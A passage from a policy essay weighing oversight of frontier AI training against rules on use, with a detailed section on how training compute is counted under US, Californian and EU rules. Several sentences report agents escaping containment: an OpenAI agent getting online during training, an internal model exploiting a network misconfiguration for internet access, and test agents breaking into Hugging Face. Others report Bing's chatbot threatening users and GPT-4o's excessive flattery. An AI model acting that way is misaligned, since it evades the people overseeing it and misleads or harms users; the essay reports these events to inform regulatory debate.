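Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, answered *Frontier AI Regulation* within days in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He describes a model as a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another. It does nothing until someone connects it to a system that can act, so Howard concludes that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself. He also argues that nobody can make a general-purpose tool, such as a model, a computer or a pen, safe against every misuse. The law normally punishes the person who does harm with such a tool, not its maker.

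Howard does support some regulation, including rules for high-risk uses such as medicine. He would also require people to disclose any plan to connect an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and some connections would need safety checks and audits in advance. In April 2024, he wrote that if the law holds creators of general tools liable for whatever others do with them, only big companies with well-funded legal teams will be able to make such tools (reprinted in Willison, 2024).

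Andrew Ng, who helped to found Google's deep-learning group, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made much the same case against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The governor vetoed it. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which engineers can put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued that safety rules make more sense for the finished machine. In *Regulating AI*, an American Enterprise Institute interview, Bronwyn Howell adds that a model developer often has no idea who will use its model later, whereas a drug maker has contracts with the people who handle its product and can control the conditions of use.

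The point about general-purpose tools has held up well. The claim that training is only calculation was a fair description of GPT-4's pretraining, but it no longer holds. By 2026 developers were training agents by letting them run code, and the OpenAI agent that first got online did so during a training run. Howard could answer that this was a developer using its own model. But then a law on use would have to cover what developers do in their own training environments, which would remove much of the disagreement over whether to regulate training or use.

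Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, shares Howard's instincts but supports some rules that apply before release. He thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and would rather apply existing laws to AI applications, sector by sector. But he calls rules on training security the least controversial of the current proposals, and he would require developers to monitor their agents and report serious incidents involving internal models. He mentions another case, from September 2026, in which an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

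*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules on use can be just as burdensome as rules on models, and often more so, because compliance costs discourage people from adopting AI. The paper counts only five to ten American firms at the frontier, whereas a use-based law could reach every hospital, bank and school that buys an AI product.

Punishing users also does not address the externality problem, which Kolt (2024) gives as one reason AI companies spend too little on safety. Most safety-critical industries have rules at several stages. An article in Lawfare gives the example of aviation, where the American regulator approves a new aircraft before it flies and other rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers.

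### Society can adapt

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity or the internet, which had large effects but took decades to spread. They call AI "normal" because they think organisations adopt a new ability slowly, especially for important work, and people have time to notice problems and adjust. They do not mean that AI is mundane or predictable, as they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

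Narayanan and Kapoor argue against controls on models because a model lacks the context to identify misuse. A criminal preparing a phishing email might use AI to read social media profiles, choose a target and write a persuasive message. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training, which already work against human attackers.

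*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes a general strategy of resilience, meaning a society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes. It contrasts this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through measures such as licences to build models or bans on open weights. The paper argues that nonproliferation delays the spread of powerful AI by a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the whole policy.

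Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on the history of software security. Fuzzers, programs that hunt for bugs by feeding other programs unusual inputs, have long worked at a scale no human can match. Anyone can download them, including attackers, but defenders have benefited more, partly because they have better access to their own systems. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early years of the internet were painful, when teenagers could knock major websites offline.

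This is a strong argument against relying on control of training, but a weaker one against overseeing it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want transparency requirements for developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and early warning systems. They also say that good testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Someone who only wants developers to report large training runs has little disagreement with them.

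Their account of how dangerous systems get caught fits the events of 2026 less well. They expect a system to prove itself in less important settings before anyone trusts it with more important ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it steals them, its owners shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI's July test was one of these less important settings, but the correction came only after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

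Slow adoption also gives little protection inside an AI company, which can use a new model as soon as it has one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers need not wait either. Resilience is also hard to achieve, because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the American government's record on it as underwhelming. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their premise but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up. A regulator that hears early about a new hacking ability could help defenders by giving hospitals and software maintainers a head start on repairs.

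### Who gains from a licence

Howard worries most about power. Staff with full access to a model can do far more with it than customers who use it through a filtered service. They can also use it to build the next model, which extends their lead. If newcomers need a licence to build anything as good, the leading companies have an obvious reason to influence the board that grants it. Howard thinks such a board could become the most powerful group in the world. Seth Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had already argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

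The leading companies' own behaviour gives this worry some support. In September 2026 Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). A slowdown suits companies that are already ahead, so their agreement may be partly self-interested. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier, but Nvidia has its own interest because it sells the chips. But when Amodei published detailed proposals at the end of November, they met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

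But Howard's premise about insiders can support the opposite conclusion. If people with full access to a powerful model hold so much power, the public has good reason to know the model exists. For months after August 2022, OpenAI and the outsiders it chose knew far more about GPT-4 than any government did. Howard prefers open models, which would spread the power but could not be recalled.

A rule for training runs as expensive as GPT-4's would not have applied to a student or a small start-up, and filing a report would have added almost nothing to OpenAI's costs. But if the rule required a licence, officials could delay or refuse it, and companies could lobby them. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who want the government to prepare for automated AI research, take this risk seriously. One of their five tests for any measure in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is that it should not create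 a regulatory body that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

Howard also thought limits on training compute were unenforceable, because volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train a model and only surveillance of personal computers would stop them. That would be a serious problem for a government trying to prevent every large run. A reporting requirement for companies with large data centres does not need such surveillance.

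### China

American politicians in both parties talk about AI as a race with China. An article in Lawfare quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to win is to out-innovate China and not to burden developers with European-style regulation. It also quotes Democrat Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country that falls behind on AI falls behind everywhere. Applied to training, the argument is that American law would slow only developers within its reach, Chinese companies would use the time to catch up, and everyone else would be worse off.

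The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts of AI progress, disputes the middle step. Chinese companies make some of their progress by following American ones. They can steal models and methods, and train their own models on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would therefore slow China too. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on China, also says that distillation and evasion of chip export controls have kept Chinese developers close behind. It estimates that stopping both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

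A rough formula shows how far this reply goes. Let d be the length of an American delay in months, and s the share of Chinese progress that depends on copying. While the Americans wait, Chinese developers continue at (1 − s) of their usual speed, so:

lead lost = d × (1 − s)

If s were one half, a six-month delay would shorten the lead by three months. That value of s is invented, and the real one would be very hard to measure. The formula also understates the loss from a short delay, because Chinese companies could go on copying existing American models until they had caught up with them. So copying reduces the lead lost to a delay but doesn't eliminate the loss.

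Eli Lifland of the same group accepts a limit of this kind. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

The race with China may also not depend mainly on who has the best model. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* says China's advantage lies in putting technology to work in factories, consumer goods and public services. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models a year or two behind America's while pushing hard on applications. If they are right, America could lose more from rules that discourage businesses from using AI than from rules on a few very large training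 runs, which would weaken the argument that competition with China is a reason to regulate use instead of training.

For a simple duty to report, d is close to zero and the China argument has little force. It matters for permits and pauses.

### The price of delay

Some people who want regulation still oppose a pause in AI development. In the essay Lifland was answering, Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because AI has great benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders need good models too. Google, for example, has built language models into its fuzzing tools and found security flaws that older methods missed.

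Delay only postpones most benefits, but some people cannot wait for a better medicine or a repaired hospital network. The losses can also add up. If each model helps developers build the next, delaying one by three months may delay all its successors by three months.

How much delay a rule causes depends on what the developer can do in the meantime. A late permit for GPT-4's training run would have left OpenAI's new supercomputer idle. Between training and release, government testers could have worked alongside OpenAI's red-teamers, which might have added a few days or no delay at all. The lost-benefits argument is therefore a good reason to prefer checks that run in parallel with the developer's own work, and to set deadlines for the regulator.

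### Free speech

In the United States a developer could also challenge a rule under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The cases so far mostly concern what companies have to disclose. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that judges can apply to such laws:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test when a law dictates what someone must say. The government has to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely wins.
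- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The interest must be substantial, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
- **Zauderer review**, named after a 1985 case, is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, and most laws survive it.

Elon Musk's xAI is testing these limits by challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But he chose the intermediate test over the lenient one, and said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case develops.

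xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported in July that a broad ruling for the company could endanger the newer AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Lawyers and campaigners on California's side thought that unlikely. xAI has also sued over Colorado's AI law, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, and over a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. The Minnesota judge refused an injunction in September mainly because xAI had sued late and had not shown irreparable harm, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records, so that ruling did little to settle the speech question.

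A law on training is safest from legal challenge if it requires companies to disclose facts, such as a run's start date and number of operations. A published assessment of how dangerous a model might be is closer to an opinion, and the Ninth Circuit has already blocked a California law that required online companies to assess risks to children. Disclosure rules for unreleased models face a further difficulty, because Bernal relied on the interests of customers and a company could argue that an unreleased model has none.

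A limit on training itself would raise a different free speech issue. During the encryption disputes of the 1990s, a federal court in California held that source code is speech, and a developer could try to extend that ruling to model weights. The government would reply that it was regulating the operation of a large machine, whatever the resulting model might output. The xAI cases do not resolve this question. For now, free speech is a reason to draft disclosure rules carefully, and it poses a real but untested legal risk to a permit system.

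### Rules on release alone

Someone who takes the dangers seriously might still want every check to happen at release. Criminals and careless customers need access to a model before they can misuse it. A release is easy to see, and testers can run tests on a finished model that they cannot run on a plan. These are good reasons, and they explain why some bills would require government approval before release but not before training.

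The American government has already used this kind of control. According to Parekh, in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Removing products from the market could not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in a month later, because the prototype that carried it out was not for sale.

Release rules would have addressed nearly all of GPT-4's dangers, because GPT-4 could do so little without a human user, but they are not enough for agents that can attack other computers during training.

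### GPT-4 in hindsight

People predicted many harms when GPT-4 came out. The pause letter warned of a flood of propaganda, mass automation of jobs and loss of control over civilisation. OpenAI's system card was more specific. It listed invented facts, influence campaigns, help with weapons and cyberattacks, overreliance on the model, and faster competition between developers.

Some of the milder predictions came true quickly. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. OpenAI reported in February 2024 that hackers linked to four governments had used its services for tasks such as translating, fixing code and drafting phishing messages. In May 2024 it reported that five covert influence campaigns had also used its services, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience as a result.

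The gravest predictions did not come true. There is no public record of GPT-4 escaping human control or enabling an attack that killed large numbers of people. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks related to planning a biological attack. Half of them had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. The groups with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

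The evidence about misuse is incomplete, and much of it comes from OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers know very little about how malicious actors use AI. Public databases of AI incidents depend on news reports, so they omit incidents that journalists don't cover.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot is the best candidate for a case in which earlier oversight would have helped. Microsoft began a limited preview of it in February 2023, before the official launch of GPT-4, and later confirmed that it ran on an early version of that model. In long conversations the chatbot insulted and threatened users, and it urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. An inspector who had spent a few days talking to the model in late 2022 might well have found the problem, but so might one who arrived just before the preview. The episode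 is therefore an argument for testing before release, not specifically for oversight of training.

Earlier oversight would have done less about the other harms. OpenAI's testers knew that GPT-4 invented facts, and OpenAI said so at launch. Influence campaigns become visible after release, in how accounts behave. One of the most serious problems appeared later, in GPT-4's successor GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it made the model flatter users excessively, and that August the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company over their son's suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The flattery came from a change in post-training, so a rule that applied only to large increases in computing would probably not have covered it.

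Judging by the public record, oversight of GPT-4's training would have prevented very little, but it could have produced information. A government would have known in 2022 that the model existed and how much computing it took. It could have asked for the missing test of whether a fine-tuned GPT-4 could copy itself, and it might have corrected the bar exam percentile before the launch.

A good outcome is weak evidence about a small risk, so none of this proves that oversight was unnecessary. Suppose one expert had put the chance of a disaster from GPT-4 at 5% and another had put it at 0.1%. An observer who trusted them equally before the launch should afterwards favour the second by only about 51 to 49, because the first also gave a safe result a 95% chance. If the risk had been 5%, it would have been worth a lot of effort to reduce, and GPT-4 would still most likely have caused no disaster.

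OpenAI's voluntary testing may also have contributed to the good result, which would make the result partly evidence for checks. The same caution applies to bad outcomes such as the Hugging Face break-in, which does not by itself show that a regulator would have prevented it.

### A break-even sum

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Let C be the cost of the delay that oversight causes, H the size of the feared harm, r the share of the risk that oversight removes, and p the chance that the harm would happen without oversight. Oversight pays for itself when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

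p × r × H > C, or p > C / (r × H)

As an illustration only, suppose that delay costs $2 billion, the harm is $1 trillion, and oversight removes a fifth of the risk. Then r × H is $200 billion, and oversight pays when the chance of harm is above 1%. The answer moves a long way when the inputs do:

| Change to the example | Oversight pays if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 1% |
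| Delay costs $20 billion | 10% |
| The harm is $100 billion | 10% |
| Oversight removes only 2% of the risk | 10% |
| Delay costs $200 million | 0.1% |

The two sides disagree about all four numbers. Critics say that C should include lost benefits, lost ground to China and lost freedom. Supporters think a well-designed check would overlap with the developer's own testing, so C would be small. Some people set H so high for extinction that almost any chance of it would justify almost any C, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that calculations with infinite losses lead to absurd conclusions.

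They also reject estimating p. Forecasters can't work out the probability of an AI catastrophe from past records, as a car insurer does with accidents, or calculate it, as a poker player does from the cards. They rely on personal judgement instead, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Supporters can fairly reply that a regulator only needs to decide whether p is above or below the break-even point. This reply helps when the break-even point is very low, but not when serious estimates fall on both sides of it.

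The value of r deserves more attention. A fifth seems high for GPT-4, since earlier oversight would have prevented little. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting who can build AI might make catastrophe more likely, by weakening defenders and making everyone depend on a few models. If they are right, r is negative, and no value of p can justify the policy.

A modest rule is much easier to defend. If a duty to report large training runs cost $10 million and removed 1% of the same trillion-dollar risk, it would pay for itself if the chance of harm were above 0.1%.

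## What counts as a training run and how its computing is counted

Even a simple duty to report large training runs requires a way to measure the computing they use. Two developers who do the same work should arrive at the same total, and neither should be able to reduce it by describing the work differently. The arithmetic is fairly easy, but deciding what to count is much harder because a modern model goes through several stages of training, often using other models.

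### Two ways to count the operations

One method works from the size of the model. For each token of training text, the computer does about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. It then does about four more per weight to work out how the weights should change. That gives:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the 3.14 × 10^23 that OpenAI published.

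The formula suits dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, uses a tenth of them for each token, and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Counting all the weights gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the chips would do only about 6 × 10^24. These figures fall on opposite sides of the 10^25 FLOP threshold in European law.

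The other method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that peak they achieve on average. For GPT-4, unofficial reports describe about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for some 95 days at roughly a third of their peak, which is 312 trillion operations per second in the number format usual for training. Ninety-five days is about 8.2 million seconds, so:

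25,000 × 8.2 million × 312 trillion × 1/3 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches Epoch AI's estimate, but the match is weak confirmation if both rest on the same reports.

U is usually the least certain input, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. A developer can read it from its own records, but outsiders have to guess. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which accept both methods, assume 50% in their worked examples. With that value, GPT-4's total would be 3.2 × 10^25.

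The Commission asks for estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. If a developer estimates 8 × 10^24, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is over the European threshold of 10^25. GPT-4 would have been an easy case, since even 30% below 2.1 × 10^25 is well above the threshold.

A regulator could also check a developer's figure against its cloud provider's records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls this compute accounting. The provider does not need to know what a customer was running, because the customer's total computing use is an upper limit on any single job. The check works less well for a developer that owns its data centres or divides its work among several providers.

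### Three legal definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 imposed reporting duties for any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The order did not specify which stages of training counted, and Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) concluded in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that it was unclear even whether fine-tuning did.

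Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, it would have applied to a company that conducted "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. The threshold applied to a run instead of a model. On a narrow reading, a developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, stop, and later train the same weights with another 6 × 10^25 without either run exceeding the threshold. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the rule in January 2025, before the rule had taken effect.

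California kept the 10^26 threshold but wrote a better definition. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) counts the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* interprets this as a cumulative total, so computing from later runs also counts toward the threshold.

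The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the cumulative computing used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, this total includes computing for all activities meant to improve the model's abilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computing that contributed, or will contribute, to what the model can do, with some exceptions. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps to identify which models are general-purpose, and GPT-3 would have been above it.

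The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

There is no good evidence that the Commission has revised the guidelines since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's note from July 2026, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. Both dates are probably mistakes, because the note describes the old 10^23 test and the original guidelines came out on 18 July 2025. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered only the 2025 version in May 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed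 to updating the 10^25 threshold, despite requests from experts and EU governments.

The three definitions differ most in the work that surrounds pretraining:

| Activity | Executive Order 14110 | California's SB 53 | EU Act and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Unclear | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Unclear | Counts | Counts, except training a separate reward model |
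| Making synthetic data | No wording | No wording | Counts, unless the data is public |
| Training the teacher for distillation | No wording | No wording | Does not count |
| Abandoned runs | No wording | No wording | Failed experiments do not count |
| Merging models | No wording | Unclear, perhaps a "material modification" | Training of all the merged weights counts |
| More training of an old model | Unclear | Counts | Counts |

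### What goes into the total

Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. The European Commission counts the computing used to generate it, including for samples the developer threw away. If a model generates 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the 10. Data that anyone can download is exempt, since a developer may not be able to tell it from other public text.

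This makes a large difference. Generating a token takes about 2P operations, against 6P for training on one. If a developer generates G tokens and trains on D of them, using models of the same size for both, the total is:

C ≈ 2PG + 6PD

If ten tokens are generated for each one kept, the first term is 20PD, and more than three quarters of the computing goes into generating the data. A rule that counted only the computing used to update the weights would leave this out.

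Reinforcement learning works similarly, because the model has to attempt each task, often many times, before an algorithm can learn from the results. The guidelines do not mention these attempts, but the general rule about contributing to abilities should cover them. California counts computing for reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes the attempts. A regulator should state explicitly that they count. Attempts could become one of the largest parts of the total as agents take on tasks that last for hours.

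The Commission leaves out auxiliary models, such as the one OpenAI trained to predict human rankings of GPT-4's answers. It also leaves out testing and red-teaming, which is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason to test less. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would also exempt any activity that only reduces risks to society, including training a model to refuse criminal requests. The Commission counts that training because it changes the weights. The exemption would seldom matter in practice because, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much computing as pretraining. It would also invite disputes over which training was really for safety.

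Distillation is the most serious gap. A smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher" and can perform much better than models usually do with the same amount of training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that model reuse of this kind can reduce the computing needed by a factor of up to about ten, although the savings vary a lot with the method. In one set of experiments they cite, the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less computing.

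Casper and colleagues wanted the computing used to train a teacher model to count toward the student's total, and they welcomed an early draft of the European guidelines that included it. The final text excludes it, though the operations the teacher performs while writing private training data for the student should still count as synthetic data. Training the teacher usually takes much more computing than generating that data. Casper and colleagues warn that narrow counting can make a model look far cheaper than it was. For example, the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to teach it.

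Abandoned work is harder to classify. The Commission excludes failed experiments in making data, and research that helps a later model only through what people learned from it. By that reasoning, the three days of training that Anthropic discarded in February 2026 would not count if nothing from them survived in the final weights. If a developer trains ten versions from the same starting point and keeps the best, the nine rejected versions resemble both the 90 discarded answers, which count, and failed experiments, which do not. Casper and colleagues would count the rejected versions, because excluding them would make it easy for developers to leave out much of their work. That seems right when a developer trains the versions in order to choose between them, but counting every failed idea would penalise research without measuring what the surviving model can do.

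Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging their weights. The European Commission counts the computing used to train all the merged models. If two models share an ancestor, the natural reading is to count the ancestor's training once. For example, suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, trains two versions of it further with 5 × 10^23 FLOP each, and then averages them. The total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the shared training twice would give 1.7 × 10^25 and put the merged model above the 10^25 threshold, even though the shared training happened only once.

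The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pretraining starts, even after release, as work on the same model, so the computing used for updates counts toward its total. A model that began at 9 × 10^24 operations would therefore cross the European threshold of 10^25 with its third update of 5 × 10^23. California's wording is similar. Without such a rule, a developer could stay under the threshold by dividing one large run into instalments and giving each a new name.

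None of the three definitions counts the computing a model uses to answer questions. A developer can often get better answers from the same weights by letting the model run longer on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer can substitute for about 100 times more training. They would count this computing, but that would change what the law measures, because the total for the same weights would depend on how long each customer let them run. It is better to leave it out of the definition of a training run and accept that training compute is an incomplete measure of what a model can do.

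### When another company modifies the model

Most companies that adapt a model did not make it, and the Commission did not want small adjustments to turn them into regulated developers. Its rule of thumb is that a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its own training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too, and the company takes on the corresponding duties.

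If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

The European Commission set the threshold as a fraction rather than a fixed number because training on the same amount of new data takes more operations in a larger model. A fixed number would have covered minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the threshold yet.

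SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, took a similar approach. It would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million, about three tenths of its main threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower figure of 15% for deciding when fine-tuning should count towards the American threshold. They started from a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.15), and asked how much extra computing would reduce the loss by 2%, the smallest improvement they could be confident was real:

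0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The answer is 14.4% more computing, which they rounded up. On the same curve, the European threshold of one third more computing corresponds to a fall in loss of about 4%.

Both figures assume that the extra computing works like more pretraining, which it often does not. Pistillo and Villalobos mention one method that greatly improved results on particular tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original computing. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model may also take very little computing. The one-third rule is a reasonable way to decide who should do the paperwork for a substantially new model, but it is not a good way to identify dangerous modifications.

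The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another firm adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the first firm's model was below it, and the second firm added only 31% of the original computing, so under the rule of thumb neither is the provider of a model with systemic risk. This can happen whenever the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still act, since the one-third test is only indicative and the Act lets the Commission designate a model by its abilities or impact. A cleaner rule would also make a modifier responsible whenever its work brings the total above a threshold.

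### Three test cases

If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the total under the European rules is 1.1 × 10^25. The model is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk, although pretraining alone would not have reached the 10^25 threshold. If half of the reinforcement learning compute went into training a separate reward model, that half is not counted, and the total falls to 9.5 × 10^24, below the threshold. A developer close to a threshold should therefore have to provide an itemised account, as Casper and colleagues recommend, and not just a single number.

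The model's total of 1.1 × 10^25 operations is well below the American threshold of 10^26. A model that used ten times as much computing at every stage would total 1.1 × 10^26. California's law would cover that larger model because it adds the stages together. Under the executive order, coverage would have depended on whether reinforcement learning counted as training, which the order did not specify.

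**Building on another firm's model.** Suppose one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and a second company trains it further with 5 × 10^24. The addition is 42% of the original computing, which is above the one-third threshold, so in Europe the second company becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk. If it had added 3.5 × 10^24, the result would have depended on whether it knew the original figure. That amount is below 4 × 10^24, a third of the original, but above the 3.3 × 10^24 threshold that applies when the original figure is unknown. A company in this position would therefore have good reason to ask the original developer for the number. If the first company had done the extra training itself, the computing would have been added to the existing model's total and would not have created a new model.

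California's law is less clear about this situation. Suppose the same case were ten times the size, with the second company adding 5 × 10^25 operations to an original run of 1.2 × 10^26. The model would be a frontier model, because the total includes the original run. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the second company used only 5 × 10^25, so a court could decide either way on whether that company is a frontier developer.

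A hypothetical developer trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and never sells it. The teacher uses 500 billion weights for each token and generates a trillion tokens, which takes about 10^24 FLOP. Training a student model with 20 billion weights on those tokens takes another 1.2 × 10^23. The student's total under the European rules is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a ninth of the 10^25 threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to just over 3 × 10^26, or 30 times the threshold.

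Neither total describes the student well. The low total leaves out the source of the student's abilities, and the high total would place even a tiny, weak one among the most heavily trained models in the world. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering every student of a teacher above the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The second option fits this case better in principle, but the student would only just qualify at 10^24, and the right reduction would differ from model to model.

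It makes more sense to regulate the teacher model itself. California's definition does this by covering anyone who has trained a frontier model, whether or not the model is for sale. It is less clear whether European law covers an unreleased teacher. The Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, but the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product it offers others. Using a teacher to train a commercial student might count as such work, though the guidelines do not give that example. A law could remove the doubt by explicitly covering unreleased teachers and requiring developers to name the teacher when they report a student.

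### When a run begins and ends

In Europe, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run. Smaller trial runs before that do not mark its start. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their total computing before the large run begins, because they must already have reserved the chips. California's law applies to anyone who has "initiated the training" and intends to use enough computing to exceed its threshold, so a developer cannot avoid it by delaying the count until training ends. Executive Order 14110 applied even earlier, to planned training. Under the Commerce Department's proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), developers would have reported each quarter on activity planned for the following six months.

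Few developers would cross one of these thresholds unexpectedly during pretraining. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimated that the computing for a final run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, before staff and other expenses. A company that spends that much plans the number of chips and the finishing date, and it can put both into the hardware formula. It has usually chosen the model's size and the amount of data too, so it can check the result with the other formula.

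According to the reported figures, the chips used to train GPT-4 performed about 2.2 × 10^23 operations a day. At that speed, they would have matched GPT-3's training in about 34 hours and passed 10^25 operations on day 45 of 95. Reaching 10^26 would have taken more than 14 months, so the run would end far short of it. OpenAI could have known all of this before the run began.

Later training is less predictable, because a developer may extend reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving. In the first test case, the company might have planned 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, expected to finish at 9 × 10^24, and then carried on because the results were good. The Commission therefore expects a developer whose first estimate is under the line to keep monitoring its total. The calculation is simple:

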